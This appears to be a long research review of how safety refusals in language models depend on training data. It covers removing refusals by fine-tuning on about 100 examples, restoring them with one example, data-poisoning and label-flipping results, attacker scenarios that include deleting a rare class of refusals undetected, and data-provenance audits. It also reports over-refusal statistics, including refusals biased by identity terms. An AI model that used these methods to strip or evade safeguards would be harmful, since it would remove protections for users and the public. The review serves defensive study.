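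### Is the harm more concentrated than the safety?

Harmful behavior does seem somewhat more concentrated than safe behavior, but the evidence is uneven. Removing a selected 8 percent of OLMo 2's preference pairs eliminated most of one harmful behavior, but deleting the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples ranked most influential for refusal had no more effect than deleting examples at random. These experiments removed different shares of the data and concerned different stages of training. SafeTulu also tested removing only 5 percent of the Tülu 3 data, and the improvement of 3 points was small enough to be chance. So for supervised fine-tuning, there is no clear evidence that removing a few percent of the data makes a model much safer or less safe.

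An older result suggests much greater concentration. According to *Follow the Gradient*, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. The attack success rate rose above 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples. But the model trained only on those 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that they would weaken safety as part of a large dataset.

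Later tests found weaker effects. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three newer chat models on 100 examples from that research, the average harmfulness score on one benchmark was at most 1.59 out of 5. Removing 20 percent of the Tülu 3 data, chosen with the same selection method, lowered the attack success rate by at most 2.7 points.

Emergent misalignment also seems to come from many examples. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential fifth of their bad-advice training examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell only slightly.

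Toxic language appears to be spread even more widely. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents with the most influence on toxic output, and retrained. Removing up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

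They had far more success with individual tokens. They selected 2 percent of the tokens and trained the model to make them less likely, which reduced toxicity by a factor of up to ten. This suggests that the harm came from short passages scattered across many documents. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because training a model against a token does more than leaving the token out of training.

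Both the number of examples that weaken safety and their share of the data seem to matter. In one experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues, training only on 100 of the harmless requests that a model usually refuses raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average harmfulness score from 1.01 to 2.03. In the 1,000-example test, 100 such requests mixed with 900 ordinary instructions raised the smaller model's score only to 1.33. The models differ, but the ordinary data appears to have weakened the effect.

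Dilution worked less well when there were more of these examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues kept all 1,000 and added 2,000 ordinary ones, so the original examples made up a third of the data. The model then failed to refuse 96 percent of harmful requests when the added examples were conversation summaries, and 56 percent when they were math problems. In the fixed-size test, it had failed to refuse only 15 percent when the original examples made up 30 percent of the data.

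The larger number of examples may explain that difference, but the choice of ordinary data may too. The fixed-size test used general instructions, which are more like the harmful examples than summaries or math problems are and may counteract them better. The results were also erratic. The rate was 95 percent with 1,500 math problems instead of 2,000.

When an attacker plants examples in the training data, their number may matter more than their share. *Follow the Gradient* cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. It is unclear whether the same is true of examples that cause harm by accident. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of harmful examples fixed while increasing the number of general instructions, up to the hundreds of thousands in a dataset such as Tülu 3.

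## How easily can later training remove safe behavior, and how easily can it be restored?

Further training on about 100 examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and training on a single safety example can restore them. Neither result shows that the refusals originally came from a few examples. An adversary with a finished model can't delete its old training examples, because the model contains only the weights they helped produce. She can only train it further, which changes the weights whether the model learned to refuse from ten safety examples or from 100,000.

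### How much training it takes to remove refusal

*Safety at One Shot* reports that in 2023, Qi and colleagues removed a commercial OpenAI model's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples. Later models are also vulnerable. In the paper's own experiments, training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 95–99 percent in four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Ordinary examples can weaken refusal too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model on 100 randomly chosen general instructions, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Its score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, so the training damaged more than safety. The damage was more specific to safety in a Qwen2.5 chat model, whose attack success rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent while its knowledge score fell by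 less than five points. When the researchers trained only an adapter, the two models answered 2.4 and 4.5 percent of harmful requests afterward, so the loss of refusal depends heavily on how the later training is done.

### Does more safety data make refusal last?

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a larger set of safety examples protects a model. They gave the same two chat models extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, until neither version answered any of the harmful requests in their benchmark. After further training on 100 general instructions, the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples answered 85.7 percent of the harmful requests, and the one trained on 10,000 answered 59.6 percent. For Qwen, the rates were 72.4 and 67.5 percent.

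Having many more safety examples gave the finished models only modest protection. When the researchers updated all the weights on instructions they had not specially selected, the models given the larger safety set always answered fewer harmful requests, by 5 to 26 percentage points. However, training on the larger set also took about 40 times as many weight updates, and all of these models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. With gentler training, the models given the larger set sometimes did slightly worse. After adapter training on 100 instructions, the Qwen model with 10,000 extra safety examples answered 2.5 percent of the requests, and the one with 256 extra examples answered 0.1 percent.

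Both models already had safety training from Meta or Alibaba. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) avoided this complication by starting from a Llama 2 base model. They trained it on general conversations mixed with different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned each version again. The table shows attack success rates. The two smaller sets contain randomly chosen safety examples.

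| Safety examples in the original training | Before later training | After 100 harmful examples | After general instructions | After conversation summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

More safety data clearly helped against the accidental loss of safety that harmless fine-tuning can cause, but it helped much less against fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model with the most safety data started 60 points below the one with none, but was only 11 points below it after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

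Choosing safety examples carefully makes a model slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to find the examples that protect a model best. With 5,000 examples, the rate of harmful responses after harmful fine-tuning was 61 percent for the selected set and 65 percent for a random one. Across their experiments, the selected sets did about as well as the full data. These results suggest that some examples are more useful than others, but they fall far short of showing that safe behavior depends on a small core of examples.

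Variety may matter more than number. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how a model's safety changes during fine-tuning. The change depends partly on the new data and partly on a *rebound*, a tendency of the model to move back from the state it is in. Suppose a model responds safely with probability *P*. Let *a*ᵢ be the probability that a safe response begins with word *i*, and *b*ᵢ the same probability for an unsafe response. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe responses never begin with the same word,

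rebound = −*P* × Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *P*) × Σ*b*ᵢ²,

and a negative value pushes the model toward unsafe responses. For a model that nearly always responds safely, the first term dominates. If all its refusals begin with the same word, Σ*a*ᵢ² is 1 and the rebound is close to −1. If the refusals are spread evenly over ten openings, Σ*a*ᵢ² is 0.1 and the rebound is only about a tenth as strong.

Huang and colleagues could not measure these quantities in a full-sized model, but they tested the prediction. They trained two base models on four sets of safety examples, ranging from one fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost that safety faster, whether the later data was harmful or ordinary. In a related experiment, models returned quickly to their earlier behavior no matter how long the safety training had lasted.

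A thousand near-identical refusals would therefore be hard to defeat by deletion and, on this evidence, unusually easy to train away.

### Restoring refusal with one example

*Safety at One Shot* (January 2026) describes an attempt to reverse the damage with as little data as possible. The researchers fine-tuned several chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each one for ten passes on a single safety example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The table shows attack success rates.

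| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Restoring GPT-4.1's safe behavior took ten safety examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning interface accepts. The three open models needed only one, even after training on 1,000 harmful examples. Guo and colleagues had similar success with slightly larger sets. Ten safety examples brought their models' harmfulness back to zero after training on 100 general instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

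The paper's other tests suggest that the single example wasn't unusually effective, even though an algorithm had picked it from 256 candidates. The researchers tried 14 different examples on a Llama 2 model that was answering 95.2 percent of harmful requests, and each one greatly lowered that rate. The three general refusals each lowered it to between 0 and 0.3 percent. The 11 refusals about specific subjects lowered it to between 0.6 percent, for illegal activity, and 16.4 percent, for malware.

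In the example the algorithm chose from another dataset, the user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. Training on this example also lowered the Llama 3 model's attack success rate to zero. It is hard to see how a model could learn what is harmful from that exchange, so the training more likely revived refusals that the model had learned earlier.

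The paper doesn't show whether the restored models refuse too much, because the researchers ran no benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. They did check general knowledge, conversation quality and the task each model had been fine-tuned for, and the scores barely changed. The restored Llama 3 model answered fewer harmful requests than the original, which could be a sign of overcorrection. Training on ten safety examples had made s1.1-7B refuse many harmless requests, but over-refusal isn't inevitable. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested a different restoration method on XSTest's harmless requests and found no such problem.

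### Why one example might be enough

*Safety at One Shot* explains the result through the gradient of the safety example, which determines how training on it changes the weights. For each table of weights in the network, the gradient is a table of the same size. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that table into separate directions with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The share of the gradient that lies in the strongest *k* directions is

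(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).

In four models, the top 20 of thousands of possible directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient, which makes it *low-rank*. The directions for one general refusal overlapped strongly with those for the whole set of 256, scoring 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. If all refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, training on one can have much the same effect as training on all of them.

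This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reported figures cover only safety examples, so they don't show whether refusals differ from other short examples in gradient rank or overlap. The rank of a single example's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the example, so a very short exchange will produce a low-rank gradient whatever its topic. The 256 examples may also cover so many directions that almost any short example would overlap with them.

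In a more convincing experiment, the researchers also restored safety by directly changing the weights of damaged models, using only the top 20 directions of the safety gradient. This result also fits the small effect of model size, since Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. When the researchers made the weight change too large, however, the models began to refuse harmless requests.

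There is good evidence that these directions aren't specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five models. They then fine-tuned the models on either math problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the harmful behavior than keeping the part along random directions, but it also preserved more of the improvement in math. When they trained on a mixture of both and removed the part along the main directions, the harmful behavior and the math improvement both decreased. Any training seems to change a model most easily along these directions. One safety example may work because it acts along them, but a defender couldn't prevent changes along them without also blocking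 useful learning.

### Do removal and restoration have one cause?

Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is easy to remove and easy to restore for the same reason. In their version of the latent-knowledge explanation, safety training mainly connects a model's existing knowledge about harm to refusal, and later training breaks that connection without erasing the knowledge, so a few examples can repair it. In a related argument, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few words of a response.

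Some of the evidence fits this account well. After fine-tuning on 100 general instructions, the Llama model's internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew sooner and ended up stronger. Guo and colleagues also forced damaged models to begin each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the model with 10,000. More of the safety training apparently remained in the model with 10,000 examples, even though both models had lost most of their refusals.

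Other parts of the evidence are less persuasive. An apology at the start of a reply would probably lead many models to decline harmless requests too, and Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97 percent of its preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would have restored the preference wherever in the network the damage was.

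Researchers also disagree about how sensitive safe behavior is to changes in a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) locates safety in a few directions in which small changes to the weights have large effects. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusal less sensitive to such changes, and that the sensitivity returned in the last layers only after further training.

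The restoration results are better evidence that some of the earlier safety training survives. The same safety example brought Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen to three different attack success rates, each close to or somewhat below the model's original rate. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no reason to expect rates so close to the originals. Huang and colleagues found another trace of earlier training. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until safety was back at its starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time recovered faster the second time.

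These effects aren't limited to safe behavior. Huang and colleagues also trained models to give harmful advice, and a few steps of ordinary training removed most of that behavior too. They found the faster relearning even in models trained to write in a positive or negative tone. Easy reversal may be typical of behavior learned in a short fine-tuning run. But Li, Tang and colleagues cite research in which deliberately planted harmful behaviors survived later safety training.

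A shallow change that later training can disrupt and repair is therefore a plausible common cause, although nobody has established exactly where that change is. *Safety at One Shot* tested only models that already had safety training. A useful test would be to take a base model that has seen very few refusals and train it on the same single safety example. If the model still complied with most harmful requests, that would confirm that the example revives refusal instead of teaching it.

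Even if the account is right, we can't infer from it how many examples produced the change. Guo and colleagues trained some models to refuse with 256 examples and others with 10,000, and in both cases further training on 100 general instructions removed much of the refusal behavior.

### Mixing safety examples into later training

A developer can also add safety examples to the new data so that the model keeps training on refusals. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples best preserve safe behavior. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions plus a small number of examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset.

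They sorted that dataset into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused. Fifty refusals of harmful requests protected the model better than fifty examples of any other type. They then compared random examples from the whole dataset with refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks using disguised harmful requests succeeded. With no safety examples, about 58 percent did.

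| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread over kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most with 100 to 150 examples and made little difference by 500. In initial safety training, too, careful selection matters mainly when training is light. Over-refusal rose as the researchers added more safety examples, so a small, varied set limits over-refusal as well as cost.

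The main experiments appear to have used a base model, in which case they measured how well the examples taught refusal more than how well they preserved it. But the varied refusals also worked better than random examples in a Llama 3 chat model that already had safety training. The model's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.70 with 100 varied refusals and 0.83 with 100 random examples.

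Mixing safety examples into later training data works better against accidental damage than against deliberate attack. When Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3 percent of the later data, the attack success rate of their best-protected model fell from 29.7 to 2.7 percent after training on conversation summaries, and from 32.3 to 21.7 percent after training on general instructions. When they made safety examples 10 percent of the harmful data, the rate fell from 64.0 to 44.3 percent.

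That result is worse than the one in *Safety at One Shot*, where one safety example undid the effect of 100 harmful ones. The models and methods differ, but the order of training probably matters. Harmful examples in the same mixture counteract a safety example, which doesn't happen when the safety example comes afterward. A provider who can choose when to add safety examples should probably save some for the end.

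### Three adversaries

Whether an adversary would benefit from knowing which safety examples mattered most depends on what she can change.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it however she likes. She will leave out any protective examples, and nobody will restore the model's safe behavior afterward. A list of influential safety examples wouldn't help her, because she can't remove their effects one by one and doesn't need to. Nor does it matter to her how many examples taught the model to refuse. A developer can try to make safe behavior harder to remove by using more varied safety data or by starting safety training before fine-tuning.

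A customer of a fine-tuning service has less control, because she only uploads data, while the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. The provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples, test the result, and restore refusal before anyone uses the model. One-example restoration is most valuable here because it adds only a minute or two of computing time. Whether safe behavior is concentrated in a few of the original safety examples again matters little, but knowing what those examples are might help the customer remove it. Hsiung and colleagues found that models usually lost more safety when the later data resembled their original safety examples, and they recommend keeping those examples private. The effect was often small. With 5,000 safety examples, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on general instructions was 44.7 percent when the two datasets were similar and 39.7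 percent when they were not.

Concentration would matter most to an attacker who can tamper with the safety data before training. If refusal depended on fifty examples, the attacker could delete just those fifty, and the change would be hard to detect. For refusal in general, the evidence suggests that knowing which examples to target would help the attacker little. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* found that deleting selected examples did no more damage than deleting random ones, and that rewriting random examples did most of the damage that rewriting selected ones did.

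Her best target might be a rare kind of refusal, such as the one taught by the hypothetical 20 examples about tracking a former partner, because losing it would barely change average scores. The loss might also be harder to repair with a general safety example, since a model that never learned to refuse those requests would have no such refusals to restore.

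## What can an audit of the training data show about where safe behavior came from?

An auditor with full access to the training data can trace many safety examples to the people and models that wrote them. The auditor can also test whether safe behavior depends on any one source by retraining the model without each source in turn. Publicly available safety datasets have fewer independent sources than their names suggest, and many of their refusals come from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can rarely audit a leading commercial model this way, because its developer doesn't publish the data.

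### What an auditor would want to know

An auditor would first ask which datasets the safety examples came from and who or what wrote the responses. The auditor would also ask whether anyone later changed the examples, and which requests the model would stop refusing if the developer had to withdraw one source.

One reason to ask where safe behavior came from is that developers sometimes withdraw data sources. Lambert and colleagues left ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, out of the Tülu 3 data because the users who shared the conversations had not agreed to their use in training. Another reason is that attackers can tamper with the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which attackers manipulated a model by flipping the labels on 0.3 percent of its preference pairs, or planted a hidden harmful behavior by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data.

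### Many datasets, fewer sources

The table traces four collections of safety-related examples. The last is the half of Li, Yu and colleagues' LIS dataset that teaches a model not to refuse harmless requests.

| Collection | Where the requests came from | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | People's attacks on an Anthropic model, reworded by GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests | GPT-4, with disguises based on real users' jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 |
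| WildGuardMix, as used in Tülu 3 | Models, real users and paid annotators | GPT-4o |
| LIS, harmless half | OR-Bench, an existing dataset, rewritten by Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Flash |

Other companies' models also influence datasets without writing the responses. Li, Yu and colleagues note that STAR-1's developers kept the 1,000 examples that GPT-4o scored highest. CoCoNot, the third safety dataset in Tülu 3, contains requests that OpenAI's models helped write.

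A dataset can contain less distinct material than its number of examples suggests. For example, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset that pairs each disguised harmful request with the same refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version of that request.

Separate datasets can also draw on the same source. WildJailbreak's developers collected jailbreak tactics from two sets of real chatbot conversations, one of which was WildChat. Tülu 3 includes 50,000 WildJailbreak examples and 100,000 WildChat conversations, so deleting the conversations would leave some of their influence behind. When Lambert and colleagues deleted them, the model's safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2, so the score evidently didn't depend on any refusals in those conversations.

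Studies of small safety datasets overlap in a similar way. Kim and Kim, Habibi and colleagues, and Pham and colleagues all drew on the data that Bianchi and colleagues had used, so the evidence that a few hundred refusals are enough rests partly on one collection of questions. Bianchi and colleagues also trained one of their automated judges on Anthropic's ratings of the same kind of attack, and used OpenAI's moderation tool as another. They acknowledge that the tool could introduce bias, since an OpenAI model had written the training responses. If the training data and the judge both miss some kind of harm, the test won't reveal it.

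This kind of reuse is common. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that the datasets used after pretraining borrow heavily from one another, which researchers miss when they treat each dataset as independent. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced mathematics and other reinforcement-learning datasets, which required searching web pages and papers by hand, and found that later datasets often reused material without credit.

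### Redundant examples can depend on one source

A model's safe behavior may depend on the source that supplied most of its refusals, even if it doesn't depend on any particular refusal. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix provide 100,000 of the 110,983 examples in Tülu 3's safety datasets. OpenAI's models wrote the refusals in WildJailbreak and new responses for WildGuardMix. Deleting a random tenth of these examples would probably have little effect, but excluding text from OpenAI's models could remove most of them.

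Redundancy also gives less protection against errors when the examples share an author. Suppose 1,000 people each write one refusal, and each has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake. About 50 refusals will be wrong, but the other 950 will mostly outweigh them. If one model instead writes all 1,000 and misunderstands requests about stalking, every refusal on that subject may be wrong in the same way. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data sources, warns that datasets written by models can pass on those models' biases.

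The largest source may be easier to replace than a smaller one. A developer who loses GPT-3.5's refusals can have another model answer the same requests. CoCoNot supplies only a tenth of Tülu 3's safety examples, but it also covers requests that a model should decline or question for reasons other than harm, such as missing information. If the other datasets have no such requests, losing CoCoNot could remove this behavior while barely changing the average safety score.

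### What audits of Anthropic's dataset found

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, released in 2022, shows that a dataset's label can be misleading. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic paid workers to try to provoke a chatbot into harmful behavior and mark the more harmful of two of its responses, but did not give them a definition of harm.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) was the first outside audit of the dataset. The auditors read about 4,200 conversations that the workers had chosen as more harmless, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8 percent contained an acceptable refusal or a useful explanation of the harm. In 44.5 percent, the response was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question. The other 43.7 percent were harmful, and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The auditors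 classified each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

They then tested what models learn from the data. They trained three older models, chosen because they had little or no earlier safety training, on the helpful part alone and on the full dataset. They also trained on a version of the data that left out every request containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows refusal rates on XSTest.

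| Model | Unsafe requests, helpful part only | Unsafe requests, full data | Safe requests, helpful part only | Safe requests, full data | Safe requests, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Models trained without the harmless part of the data refused almost nothing, so that part was necessary for these models to learn to refuse. But some of the responses counted as refusals were probably failures to understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and their models had begun to apologize for not understanding.

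The models also learned from the data to refuse safe requests more often when the requests mentioned certain groups of people. The GPT-2 model refused 92 percent of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30 percent of those that mentioned young people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. Removing requests with identity terms reduced over-refusal in two of the three models.

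A larger audit used language models to look for wrong labels. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, examined all 160,800 training pairs. They asked a model which response the worker had preferred, first with the pair alone and then after showing it a similar pair with its label. The effect of the similar pair is

log *p*(recorded label | similar pair shown first) − log *p*(recorded label | nothing shown first).

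A strongly negative value suggests that the two labels conflict. Song and colleagues averaged this value over 15 similar pairs and flagged the 8,500 pairs whose averages were most unusual for their neighborhood. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that appeared to contradict it most. It found a contradiction in 41 percent of the comparisons, including cases where a worker had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. It judged the flagged pair itself to be wrong 32.4 percent of the time, versus 14.9 percent for randomly chosen pairs.

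Estimates of the share of bad labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39 percent, far above the rate in Song and colleagues' random sample. The share is hard to estimate partly because judges disagree. When Song and colleagues had three companies' models review flagged pairs from the test data, all three gave the same verdict on only 48 percent.

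Many of the wrong labels may do limited damage because the surrounding data contradicts them. A model trained on the full dataset agreed with the recorded label on 71 percent of clean pairs but only 41 percent of the pairs that Gemini had judged wrong. It often learned the opposite of the wrong label from the rest of the data. But the audit finds errors by looking for disagreement between neighboring pairs, so it may miss them when one source is consistently wrong about a subject that no other source covers.

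Datasets that are each consistent can also conflict with one another. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's workers tended to prefer responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals. A developer who combines the two datasets may be training a model both to refuse and to avoid refusing.

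### A workable audit

The same techniques can be combined into an audit that a developer, or an outsider with access to the data, could carry out.

1. **List the sources.** For each safety example, record the dataset, the author of the request, the author of the response and any later changes. The changes matter because Lambert and colleagues, for example, removed examples that overlapped with their tests or contained words such as "OpenAI". The auditor should then group the examples by author as well as by dataset, so that shared dependence on one company's model becomes visible.
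2. **Score the examples with a cheap method and add up the scores for each source.** *Traceprop* (2026) describes a tool that does this, though its developers tested the source totals on tables and images, not language models. The totals should only decide which sources to test first.
3. **Remove one source at a time and retrain a small copy of the model.** The source has to go from every stage. Tülu 3 reuses all of CoCoNot's requests and about half of those from the other two safety datasets in preference tuning, so removing them from supervised fine-tuning alone would be an incomplete test.
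4. **Compare each result with random removal.** To test WildJailbreak, the auditor would delete its 50,000 examples from one copy and a random 50,000 of the 110,983 safety examples from another. If the first copy becomes less safe than the second, the source matters for more than its size.
5. **Report the results by kind of harm**, and include disguised requests and harmless ones.

An auditor could also separate the effect of a source's requests from the effect of its responses by keeping the requests, having a different model write new responses, and training again. If the model stays safe after this change but not after the whole source is removed, its safety depends more on the requests than on who wrote the responses.

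Scoring the training examples is the part of an audit that takes little compute. The gradient method in *Follow the Gradient* needed about eight GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to score all of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Song and colleagues' method took 9.7 GPU-hours for Anthropic's dataset. They estimate that a standard gradient method would have taken 100.5, and that valuing each example by retraining would have taken at least 2,600.

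Retraining by source takes less compute than retraining by example because there are few sources. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. Testing the three safety datasets would require one copy trained on everything, three copies that each lack one dataset, and three with matched random removals. Training each copy three times would take 21 runs and about 4,000 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning. The same runs with a 1-billion-parameter model would take roughly 500 GPU-hours if compute falls in proportion to the model's size. Repeated runs are worthwhile because Lambert and colleagues found that results varied noticeably with the random starting point.

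Results from a small copy may not hold for the full model. The models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained had almost no other source from which to learn refusal, so the effect of the data was easy to see. A current base model may already refuse many harmful requests, so the same source could have much less effect on it. A copy that starts from an existing base model also can't show what would happen if the developer removed related text from pretraining. An auditor should repeat at least the most worrying result on a larger model.

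### What access to the data cannot settle

Even a complete dataset may lack a record of its origins. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that links each training record to its raw source, but developers can't add that history to an existing dataset. The tool also traces only one step back, so it would not trace a refusal copied through three datasets to its original author.

Influence scores can't settle where safe behavior came from, because they differ between models and a source can matter as a whole even if its individual examples score low. According to *DebugLM* (2026), the scores also become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training. *DebugLM* instead trains the model to link its responses to tags for the datasets behind them. The tags could help an auditor find the source of a behavior, but they would not show whether the behavior would disappear without that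 source.

### What developers disclose

A few developers publish enough for a full audit. The Allen Institute for AI does this for Olmo 3, and Nvidia has released much of the data for its Nemotron 3 models. Most companies that publish model weights, including DeepSeek and Meta, do not publish the training data. Companies that keep their weights private usually describe the data only in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by contractors or models. Outsiders can measure how often these models refuse requests, but they can't remove a source from the training data and retrain the models.

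The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, though the summary doesn't have to cover individual examples. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning for safety. Companies must name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. They must also state whether they used their customers' data and which AI models generated synthetic data.

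The last item could partly show who wrote the refusals, since a company might have to name another developer's model. But the template counts a public dataset as large only if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text. Safety datasets are tiny compared with trillions of tokens of web pages, so a company could describe them in general terms without naming them. The company also doesn't have to disclose how many safety examples there were, which model wrote which responses, or whether anyone altered them. To find out what would fail without one source, an auditor would still need the data and the computing power to retrain the model.
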